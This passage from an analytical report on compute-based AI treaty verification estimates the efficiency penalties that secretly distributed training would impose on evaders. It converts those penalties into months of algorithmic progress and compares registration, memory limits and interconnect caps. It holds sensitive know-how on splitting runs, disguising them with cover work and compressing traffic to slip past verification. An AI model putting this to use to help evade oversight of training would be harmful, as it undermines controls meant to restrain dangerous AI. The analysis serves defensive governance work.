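With these invented rates, both very fast and very slow runs are riskier than one of about a year. The fastest runs would do worse than the table shows, because training with more replicas is less efficient and would increase the total work. Better protection for whistleblowers mainly raises the monthly risk, which pushes evaders toward shorter runs, while tracking chip purchases raises the risk per site, which pushes them toward longer ones. If a verifier does only one of these, evaders can easily adjust by changing the length of the run.

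Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to use most of the time available despite the accumulating risk. Forcing them to finish in six months would not prevent violations of the treaty draft. The simulated run that reaches 10^25 FLOP after discounts in 740 days would perform about 6.7 × 10^24 raw operations in six months, which is almost seven times the draft's limit but below the European threshold.

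### What each actor lacks

A company in a commercial race is short of time. If its normal run lasts three and a half months and the limit is between 4.4 and 8 months, extra time can cover a penalty factor of only about 1.3 to 2.3. The company has to cover the rest with extra chips, and it may own enough of them, though using them delays its other projects. Its main constraint is the delay that remains after it has added every chip that still speeds up the run. A compute penalty of 4 may hardly matter to a company with many idle chips, but a fourfold slowdown that more chips can't reduce would make the model obsolete before release.

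A rich state under a treaty may have money and patience but only a limited number of chips it can hide, so its main constraint is the penalty factor measured in chip time. Ten thousand hidden H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 740 days. At a penalty factor of 4, the resulting model would be as good as one from an undisguised run of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At a factor of 12, it would match one from an undisguised run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

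A state that cannot obtain more chips also has less reason to keep its training run short. It can't use better hardware or a bigger budget, so it would gain from starting later only through better software. If software improves by 50 percent a year, as the treaty assumes, the longest sensible run becomes 1 ÷ 0.405, or about two and a half years. States may also face a lower risk of discovery each month. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against non-state evaders but not against states, whose insiders are harder for a foreign program to reach. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about whistleblowers, because people working on a secret run may fear what it could produce.

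A small group is short of money. If it rents chips, using more of them costs the same as running longer, because the bill depends on total chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour and 40 percent of peak speed, an undisguised run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million. A penalty factor of 4 raises that to $83 million.

Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, while a year of electricity for one costs about $1,100 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A group that already owns its chips can therefore absorb much of the penalty by training for longer, at little extra cost, and the main barrier is the initial purchase. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware costs $1.6 million at the treaty draft's limit, $31 million at the European threshold and $3.8 billion at California's. Many small groups could afford the cheapest of these runs, but almost none could afford the most expensive.

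These constraints depend as much on an actor's situation as on its type. A state that suspects a rival of running its own secret project is as short of time as a company in a race, while a company can wait if it is under a treaty that has slowed its competitors. An analyst who does not know which situation applies should report the compute penalty and the remaining delay separately, because the penalty that deters an actor depends on which resource it lacks.

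## Converting a penalty into months of algorithmic progress

Training methods improve every year, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute over time. An analyst can therefore express a penalty factor as the time needed for better methods to offset it.

### The formula

Better algorithms raise a run's effective compute, the honest-baseline compute that would give an equally good model. If the honest baseline keeps using today's algorithms while the evader adopts new ones, then

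effective compute = raw compute × (yearly gain)^years ÷ penalty factor

The yearly gain is the number of times less compute a run needs for the same result after a year of algorithmic progress. Progress has canceled the penalty once (yearly gain)^years equals the penalty factor. Solving for time gives

months = 12 × ln(penalty factor) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

Suppose an evader performs 9 × 10^24 FLOP at a penalty factor of 3. Its model is as good as one from an honest run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then a year from now the same hidden chips could match an honest run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP that uses today's algorithms.

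The table applies the formula to four penalties. Rahman's simulations give 1.3 at the treaty draft's limit and about 3 for training over 100 Mbps lines. Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 replicas gives 6. The penalty of 350 comes from one of the verification designs compared later. The 1.5-fold gain is Rahman's assumption for a strict treaty.

| Penalty factor | Months at a 1.5-fold yearly gain | Months at threefold | Months at sixfold |
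|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 33 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 53 | 20 | 12 |
| 350 | 173 | 64 | 39 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the penalty adds the same number of months, about 7.6 at a threefold yearly gain. Errors in large penalties therefore matter less than they seem to. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the penalty range of 9 to 20 converts to 24 to 33 months. An error in the yearly gain affects every entry, and raising the gain from threefold to sixfold shortens them all by 39 percent. The last row also assumes three to fourteen years of steady progress, which nobody can forecast with confidence.

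### How researchers measure the yearly gain

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, given the compute used to train them. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used benchmark scores instead.

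Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models approach full marks. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. Their method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

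Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes and a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

yearly gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but had no strong reason to leave it out.

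They also tracked the models with the highest b, meaning those that achieved the most for their compute, and found a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40. An evader short of chips would want the most efficient recipe, so the ninefold figure may fit its case better than the sixfold one.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a much lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest size, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

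| Evidence | Yearly gain | Months to cancel a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small models with public recipes and data | 1.9 | 21 |
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 12 |
| Benchmarks, most capable models | 6 | 7 |
| Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9 | 6 |

### Text prediction and capability give different answers

Part of the spread comes from what each study counts as performance. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, like o1, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a higher capability score, 149 against 127. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51, which their formula makes equivalent to about 80 times the training compute, whereas there is almost no gap in pretraining loss. The factor of 80 overstates the improvement in training, because o3 also uses far more compute on each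 answer.

An analyst should therefore measure the penalty and the yearly gain in the same way. Penalties from DiLoCo experiments are based on pretraining loss, so the older threefold figure fits them best. A penalty for a whole project, including reinforcement learning, should be compared with a gain based on capability.

OpenAI's recent loss data cannot yet supply a better pretraining figure. Pachocki (2026) published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Algorithms may have improved even while the loss stayed flat, because a company can use better algorithms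 to train an equally good model with less compute. An analyst would need to know each model's training compute to separate algorithmic progress from changes in compute.

Mowshowitz also reports two concerns about the data. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts the second but notes that the test used only a small amount of text.

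An investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, provides further evidence of acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets it as showing that the company's progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. If the pace of algorithmic progress alone doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and every penalty would equal half as many months of progress.

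### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixtures of experts, which might save 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but make a run four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 to one such change, the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer.

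This matters because honest developers have been increasing their compute as well as improving their algorithms, whereas an evader may have a fixed stock of hidden chips. Davidson describes two ways to calculate the gain, again with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next.

- If the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the yearly gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or 3.3.
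- The company could instead test the new algorithms at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain is 2.5.

The second calculation applies to an evader that cannot add chips. At those rates, a penalty of 3 would be worth 14 months of algorithmic progress instead of 11. Davidson guesses the real difference is small when companies compare models a year or less apart, but it could be larger over longer periods. The low figure from the small-model experiments is consistent with this, though those experiments also left out reinforcement learning and anything the leading companies kept secret. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the gain varies with scale and assumed it does not.

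### What the conversion assumes

The formula assumes that the evader gets every new improvement as soon as someone discovers it. A leading company that trains in secret might come close to this, but a state relying on published research would lag behind. Access to data matters as much as access to algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, model recipes without the new datasets improved efficiency by a factor of only about 1.24 a year. At that rate, canceling a threefold penalty would take five years.

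The formula also assumes that progress continues at a steady rate. If an agreement stopped algorithmic progress, a penalty would have no equivalent in months, because no further gains would offset it. The 1.5-fold gain in Rahman's treaty case is a guess about how well restrictions on research would work. With that gain, a penalty of 3 equals 33 months of progress, but it would equal 72 months with a gain of 1.2 and 19 months with a gain of 2.

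An agreement that limits training but not research may leave the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency almost unchanged. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that under a cap on pretraining loss, companies would keep discovering improvements they could not use, which someone could then leak or steal. If efficiency triples each year, two years of unused progress would make a run nine times as efficient, so a single theft could cancel a ninefold penalty. Larsen and colleagues therefore want limits on algorithmic progress as well.

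Finally, algorithmic improvements help the evader only if they work in a split run. Some, such as mixtures of experts, save compute but are harder to synchronize over slow links. If such problems reduced the evader's yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, a threefold penalty would take 19 months to cancel instead of 12. The penalty relative to an honest run with the same new methods would grow by half every year. Progress in low-communication training, by contrast, lowers the penalty because it helps split runs more than honest ones. Gains from reinforcement learning should carry over better than most, since generating answers is easy to spread over many sites.

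### Months of progress are not months of delay

If algorithmic progress triples training efficiency each year, a threefold penalty is worth 12 months of progress. An evader loses those 12 months only if it accepts a weaker model, about as good as an honest run on the same chips would have produced a year earlier. If it makes up for the penalty with extra chips, it finishes on time. If it trains for longer instead, the delay depends on the length of the run.

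The figure also does not measure how far the evader falls behind the leading developers, who use more compute each year as well as better algorithms. If frontier training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year and better algorithms add a threefold gain, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a model with a third of the leaders' effective compute is only about five months behind.

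While that growth continues, the evader stays about five months behind its rivals if its penalty stays the same and it adds compute at the same rate as they do. But it eventually reaches any given dangerous capability, even with a fixed stock of chips, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling. The months in the first table estimate how long the penalty delays that.

### Cheaper targets

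Anthropic's recent figures show how little compute it can now take to train a capable model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a total that includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some used considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that a threshold of 10^26 can miss highly capable models and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June.

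backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One reply to the post infers that a pause could not last as long as its planners had assumed, because secret projects would be easier. Another, by Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since would reduce this to 10^26. If so, the best models are still above California's threshold, but the compute needed to match one of them fell threefold within about a year.

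A constant penalty factor protects less and less as this happens, because the compute it multiplies is shrinking. The table shows how many hidden H100s an evader would need to match a model that takes an honest developer 10^26 FLOP today. It assumes a penalty of 3, a run of 740 days and chips running at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Start of the run | 1.5-fold yearly gain | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
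| Today | 11,700 | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| In 1 year | 7,800 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| In 2 years | 5,200 | 1,300 | 330 |
| In 3 years | 3,500 | 430 | 54 |

The penalty may also shrink as algorithms improve, because the target run gets smaller and smaller runs are easier to split. In Rahman's simulations, the penalty for matching an honest run of 10^25 FLOP is 10 to 20, but near 10^24 FLOP it is only about 1.3. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a target of 10^25 FLOP falls to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. The raw compute needed for a disguised run would then fall from 1–2 × 10^26 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^24, a reduction of 70 to 140 times, although algorithms improved only ninefold. Using a single penalty estimate for the life of an agreement would therefore overstate how long the agreement can hold.

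A verifier can respond by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep catching models of the same capability, it would have to cut the threshold tenfold every 25 months if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, or every 15 months if it grows sixfold. A threshold that starts at 10^26 would then reach the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 in roughly two and a half to four years.

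## Combining the factors and testing the estimate

Suppose an honest run would take 100 days in one cluster, and an evader splits it among eight sites. Half of the chip time at each site goes on permitted work that serves as cover. The penalty for the whole disguise is the product of these factors:

| Input | Value | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed with eight replicas | 1.5 times as much | 1.5 | Experiments on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters |
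| Share of training time spent computing | 84% | 1.19 | One 10-billion-parameter run over the internet |
| Model size | Ideal | 1 | Assumes that each site can hold the whole model |
| Batch size | Same as in the honest run | 1 | Assumption, reasonable for eight sites |
| Share of chip time left for training | 50% | 2 | Assumption, with no measurement behind it |

The result is 1.5 × 1.19 × 2, or about 3.6. On the same chips, the run would take almost a year. If the evader stopped after 100 days, its model would be about as good as one from an honest run with 28 percent of the compute.

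A 3.6-fold penalty is equivalent to 14 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or 8.5 months if it grows sixfold. Cover, the input with the weakest evidence, accounts for 7.6 of the 14 months, which is more than half. Lost learning accounts for 4.4 months and waiting for 1.9.

### A low case and a high case

The penalty is close to 1 for an evader with two large, well-connected sites that the verifier does not know about. At 10 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues got the same loss with two replicas as with one. Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that fast links keep the chips busy about 96 percent of the time, even without overlapping communication and computing. An unknown site also needs no disguise. The total penalty is therefore at most about 1.04, equivalent to less than half a month of progress. Inefficiency barely slows this evader, so the verifier has to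 find the sites.

The high case uses 10,000 sites instead of eight and keeps the other inputs the same. With Epoch AI's extrapolated learning penalty of 6, the combined penalty is 6 × 1.19 × 2, or about 14. That equals 29 months of progress at a threefold yearly gain, or 18 months at a sixfold gain.

The estimate of 14 assumes that each site works efficiently on a tiny share of the batch, so the true penalty could be higher. If every site needed 500,000 tokens per update, the combined batch would be 5 billion tokens. With a critical batch size of 76 million tokens, the batch penalty alone would be about 50. An evader who could choose would use fewer, larger sites.

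### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the eight-site estimate alone.

| Input | Range | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chip time spent on cover | 0 to 90% | 1.8 to 18 |
| Learning penalty, from two sites to 10,000 | 1 to 6 | 2.4 to 14 |
| Learning penalty, eight sites | 1.1 to 3 | 2.6 to 7.1 |
| Share of training time spent computing | 100 to 50% | 3.0 to 6.0 |

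Cover affects the estimate more than any other factor, and its effect grows steeply as its share rises. Raising that share from 50 to 60 percent increases the penalty by a quarter, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent doubles the penalty. Since nobody has measured how much cover a convincing disguise needs, an analyst should report the penalty without cover, 1.8 in this example, and show separately how much different amounts of cover would add.

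For eight sites, the upper learning penalty of 3 applies if the loss gap stays at 1.1 percent in a run of 10^25 FLOP, where closing a gap takes more compute than it does in small models. The lower value comes from better optimizers. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained models of 178 and 512 million parameters with up to 96 replicas. They varied the optimizer that each replica uses between synchronizations, and included SPlus, a simplified relative of SOAP. The table converts their losses for the larger model into compute factors, using the exponent from Charles and colleagues. The first three columns of numbers compare each optimizer with ordinary training using the same optimizer. The last column compares each optimizer with ordinary training using SOAP, which gave the best ordinary run.

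| Optimizer | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas | 96 replicas, against the best honest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10 | 20 |
| Muon | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| SOAP | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SPlus | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The penalty depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With 96 replicas, SPlus has a penalty of 1.5 against its own baseline and 2.2 against the best honest run. The penalty would be only 1.1 against an honest developer who still used AdamW. The right figure for a verifier is 2.2, because an honest developer can also choose the best optimizer.

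With SOAP, the penalty at 96 replicas is almost exactly what Epoch AI's rule predicts. That does not confirm the rule for 10,000 replicas, because each doubling still raises the penalty by a larger percentage than the last. SOAP's penalty rose by 17 percent from 16 to 32 replicas and by 28 percent from 32 to 64.

Converting the penalty to months adds another source of error. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.9 to 9, so the same penalty of 3.6 could convert to between 7 and 24 months.

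### When multiplying misleads

The eight-site estimate combines inputs from runs that synchronized at different intervals. The learning penalty of 1.5 comes from experiments that synchronized every 30 steps, while the 84 percent computing time comes from INTELLECT-1, which synchronized every 100. If INTELLECT-1 had synchronized every 30 steps, its computers would have computed for only about 11 minutes between 7-minute exchanges. They would have spent 62 percent of their time computing, and the total penalty would be 4.8.

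The analyst could instead keep the interval of 100 steps and raise the learning penalty. In a small model with eight replicas, Horoi and colleagues found that lengthening the interval from 30 steps to 120 raised the loss from 2.950 to 2.976, which would take about 20 percent more compute to offset. Including that penalty gives a total of about 4.3. If communication fully overlaps with computing, the chips never wait, and the total at 30 steps is 3.0. Each of the three totals describes a possible run, but the original 3.6 combines figures from two different runs.

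Waiting and cover can also overlap. Chips that do permitted work during an exchange are not idle, so counting those minutes as both waiting and cover overstates the penalty. In the eight-site example, full overlap of this kind would again reduce the total to 3.0.

Model size changes the other factors. Charles and colleagues found that infrequent synchronization hurts larger models less. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found the reverse at very long intervals. Lengthening the interval from 100 steps to 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. An interval penalty measured at one model size may therefore be wrong at another, and the analyst may not know whether it is too high or too low.

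The effect of the interval also depends on the optimizer. With 64 replicas of the 178-million-parameter model, Belilovsky and colleagues got a loss equivalent to a penalty of 9.5 for AdamW when the replicas averaged their weights every 30 steps, and 6.8 when they averaged after every step. Most of AdamW's penalty therefore arises before the replicas have had time to drift. Each replica applies its optimizer to a small, noisy share of the batch, and averaging the results differs from applying the optimizer once to the whole batch. For Muon, the penalty was 5.4 when the replicas averaged every 30 steps and about 40 when they averaged after every step. The two tests also combined the replicas' changes differently, which may explain Muon's result. Either way, an analyst cannot apply a Muon penalty from one setup to another.

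### The limits of Rahman's simulator

Rahman's simulator avoids some of these problems because it sets the model size, synchronization interval and number of sites together. Its seven-site run has a penalty of 1.7 in operations, close to the 1.5 assumed here for eight sites. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, since both numbers are based on the experiments by Charles and colleagues.

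The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The modeled runs extend these factors by 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in number of replicas. Even the smallest modeled run, with two sites, trains a model of 91 billion parameters, so none of the results lies entirely within the tested range.

The results are most sensitive to assumptions when several sites share one replica and compress the activations that pass between them. With 2,000 sites and each replica split into eight parts, quality-adjusted compute is 49 percent lower under Rahman's cautious values for the damage from compression than under the best-guess values. This nearly doubles the penalty, a difference equal to about seven months of progress at a threefold yearly gain.

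The correction for overtraining is also uncertain. It relies on the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind fitted to models of 70 million to about 16 billion parameters. The models in the simulated runs are far larger, and Rahman warns that the error at those scales could favor either side. This error does not affect the estimates of hardware cost or the number of sites, which depend on the compute before the correction. The simulator is therefore more reliable on whether an evader could cross a legal threshold than on how good the resulting model would be. Rahman considers the finding about the threshold robust, but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP substantially uncertain.

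### How one training run changed the simulator

Because Covenant-72B used 146-fold compression, Rahman raised the simulator's default from 16-fold to 150-fold, with an assumed penalty of 1 percent of the compute. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 14 bits for each change and its position, and carried the rest over to later rounds. In the simulator, an exchange over the same link now takes about a ninth as long.

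The eight-site estimate is out of date for the same reason. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits for every value, which is only fourfold compression. With Covenant-72B's method, INTELLECT-1's 7-minute exchanges would take about 12 seconds, if the amount of data determines their length. This would eliminate almost all the waiting and lower the total from 3.6 to 3.0.

Covenant-72B provides good evidence about compression and waiting but little about learning. It matched Llama 2 70B on fewer training tokens, which Rahman treats as validation of the simulator at that scale. Lidin and colleagues more cautiously call such comparisons "not fully controlled". The run also averaged only 17 replicas, so it cannot test predictions for hundreds or thousands.

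Accounts of the simulator's results also differ. In April 2026, MIRI wrote that a memory limit on unregistered sites "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. Rahman's paper the next month put the increase at roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The gap may reflect a different target or a change to the simulator. Anyone who quotes its results should give the date and the size of the run.

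### Signs of a bad estimate

Some estimates present a lower bound as a forecast. Rahman's results imply a penalty of 1.3 at 10^24 FLOP, but that figure counts only operations and leaves out most idle time and all cover activity. A verifier is right to plan for the lowest penalty a competent evader could achieve. A real project would probably incur a higher penalty, particularly on its first attempt, when some runs fail.

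A small experiment can mislead in the other direction. Horoi and colleagues' losses imply a 26-fold penalty for 128 replicas, but their model had 178 million parameters and each replica saw only two passages of text per step. Quoted without those details, the figure suggests that large split runs are hopeless.

Many estimates also assume unlimited training data. Rahman states this assumption explicitly and expects that repeating text in runs near 10^26 FLOP would moderately lower the model's quality. The simulator also assumes that every site finishes its work on time. Both assumptions make the estimated penalty too low.

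An untuned baseline is harder to spot. AdamW keeps a running average of how large recent gradients have been, and a setting controls how many steps it covers. When more replicas share a batch, each sees less text per step, so the average should cover more steps. Belilovsky and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including those by Charles and colleagues and by Horoi and colleagues, did not adjust this setting as they added replicas. When they retuned three low-communication methods, all three improved, and the two that rely most on AdamW gained more than the one built on Muon. Some of the penalties that older studies reported for using many replicas therefore reflect poor settings, which a capable evader would correct.

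### Testing an estimate in advance

Researchers can test an extrapolation by publishing the loss they expect before they train the model. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) reports two such results from Marin, a project that trains language models openly. Marin's scaling laws predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent, and a 129-billion-parameter model finished within 1 percent of the loss the team had registered beforehand.

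These were ordinary runs, but they show how accurate a prediction has to be. An error of 1 percent in loss corresponds to about 23 percent in compute, almost as much as the gap that Charles and colleagues measured for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters. An error of 0.2 percent corresponds to only 4 percent. Charles and colleagues say their predictions for larger models are accurate to within a few percentage points. An error of 3 percent would make the compute estimate uncertain by almost a factor of two, which is too much to confirm or reject a 1.5-fold penalty.

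A useful test would be to record predictions for a split run and an ordinary run on the same text before training, then compare the predicted gap between them with the measured gap. Errors that affect both runs equally would cancel.

### How often to revise

Low-communication training has improved quickly since 2023. The original DiLoCo experiments cut traffic up to 500-fold by synchronizing less often. By March 2026, Covenant-72B had cut it about 4,400-fold by exchanging data every 30 steps and compressing it 146-fold. Learning penalties are falling too. For 64 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, the penalty was 4.7 with IsoLoCo in July 2026 and 2.7 with SOAP in October, each measured against the same method on a single site.

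General algorithmic progress makes estimates outdated even if the penalty stays the same. The compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of 1.5 in 4.4 months at a threefold yearly gain, and in 2.7 months at a sixfold gain. That factor equals the whole learning penalty in the eight-site example. A verifier should therefore recalculate about every three months, and sooner if someone completes a much larger split run or publishes a controlled test with more replicas. Updating only the yearly gain would miss much of the change, because new training methods can also alter the learning penalty, the waiting time and the critical batch size.

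## Comparing verification designs by the loss they impose

Some verification designs make hidden training inefficient by keeping sites small or links slow. Others check what declared chips are doing, which leaves an evader little chip time for a hidden run. Both kinds can be compared by the penalty they impose on a hidden run. For designs that restrict hardware, the penalty is the extra chip time or hardware the run needs. For designs that check the work, it is at least 1/f, where f is the share of chip time the checks fail to account for.

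A high penalty can be misleading, because a design that makes one kind of run take hundreds of times more compute or time may barely affect another. Most of the published figures also come from calculations rather than tests.

### Registering clusters and limiting their memory

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. To avoid registering, an evader would have to spread a run over smaller sites. In Rahman's simulations, this carries a penalty factor of only about 1.3 at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about 3 at 10^25 FLOP with 100 Mbps links. Cluster registration works better alongside a registry of individual chips, because a less efficient run needs more chips and the evader has to get all of them without being detected through the registry.

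Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. At 10^25 FLOP, an evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and would pay about 50 percent more, bringing the total penalty to roughly 4.5. The extra sites may matter more than the extra money because setting up each one risks discovery. If that risk is 0.5 percent per site, as in the earlier example, going from 34 sites to 170 raises the overall chance of discovery from 16 to 57 percent.

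The memory limit raises costs mainly for runs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, where Rahman's cheapest setups use chips with more memory. At 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP themselves, the cheapest setups already comply because they use sites with 16 H100s.

Rahman rates the burden on honest owners as low, because research workstations and servers with eight older chips fall below both limits. A lab with eight of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips would have to register, however, because by Rahman's figures only seven fit under the computing limit and six under the memory limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that a memory limit might be enough to address distributed training. It warns that lowering the size limit instead would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

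### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Registration applies to chips outside monitored sites. Inside a declared data center, a verifier can restrict the network instead. Kulp and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pod of chips that exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Each chip would check that it was connected only to approved devices and would stop working if someone altered the pod.

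O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version that would let a regulator change how many chips may connect. They leave several questions open, including how large a pod should be, how slow its outside link should be, and how an owner could replace a broken chip without weakening the restriction. They warn that tampering with a few devices might defeat the limit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, works out what such a limit might look like for pods of 128 H100s. It uses Llama 3.1 405B as the example:

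1. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes of gradients per second.
2. For text inference, the same pod would need at most about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
3. Low-communication training might cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second.
4. A cap of 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mbps) would still allow the inference but would slow that training about 100-fold.

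Scher and Thiergart chose the cap to produce the 100-fold slowdown. The slowdown is proportional to the traffic that training needs, so if training methods cut that traffic by another factor of ten, the same cap would slow training only about tenfold.

Scher and Thiergart also consider one huge model divided among 128 pods. They calculate that even if compression shrank the traffic 100-fold, the pods would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than the same number of chips did when training Llama. But this model would be about 128 times as large as Llama, so an honest run would also process far fewer tokens per second. Compared with an honest run of the same model, the pods would be only about 16 times slower.

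*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that network restrictions are becoming less useful because large-scale training now needs about 100 times less bandwidth. This is a serious objection to a limit set just below what ordinary training uses, but a weaker one to a limit set just above what inference uses. In the Llama example, training would still produce about 15,000 times as much traffic as inference after a 100-fold reduction.

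How soon a verifier could use such limits depends on where it puts them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that limits in the networking equipment would take less than two years, with inspections and cameras to confirm that the chips have no other connections. Building new functions into the chips would take much longer. In *Part II*, a report on hardware that enforces rules on AI, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chips with built-in safeguards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development.

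### A prototype with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested an interconnect limit in July 2026 on two servers with two A100s each. Their software recorded the traffic between the servers and raised an alert when it stayed above 1 megabyte per second.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text inference | About 0.01 MB/s |
| Image generation | Up to about 0.7 MB/s |
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s |
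| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | Almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |

DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the software still detected the training because each burst far exceeded the limit. Video generation also stayed under 1 MB/s, which eases the concern that a cap strict enough to stop training would allow only text.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that an evader could not simply train for longer, because reasonable limits would slow training prohibitively, for example by 100-fold. That figure is their judgment, as they measured traffic and detection but report no measurements of training speed under an enforced cap.

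Their traffic figures allow a rough estimate. At 2,000 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 83 minutes to send. At 1 MB/s, DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. If both runs needed about the same computing time, the 1 MB/s cap would slow DiLoCo about 20-fold and ordinary training about 2,000-fold. Compressing the updates would reduce DiLoCo's slowdown.

The prototype is also easy to deceive, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge, because the software runs on the operator's own machines. The models tested fit on one or two GPUs, whereas a frontier model may need dozens. The test shows that training and inference traffic differ clearly at small scale, but it provides little evidence about the penalty for a large run or about a determined evader.

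### Lucid Computing's 350-fold penalty

The largest penalty comes from Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Claude, an AI research tool, generated the appendix containing the calculations. When Lucid published the brief, nobody had built or attacked the system, though the company planned a prototype within months.

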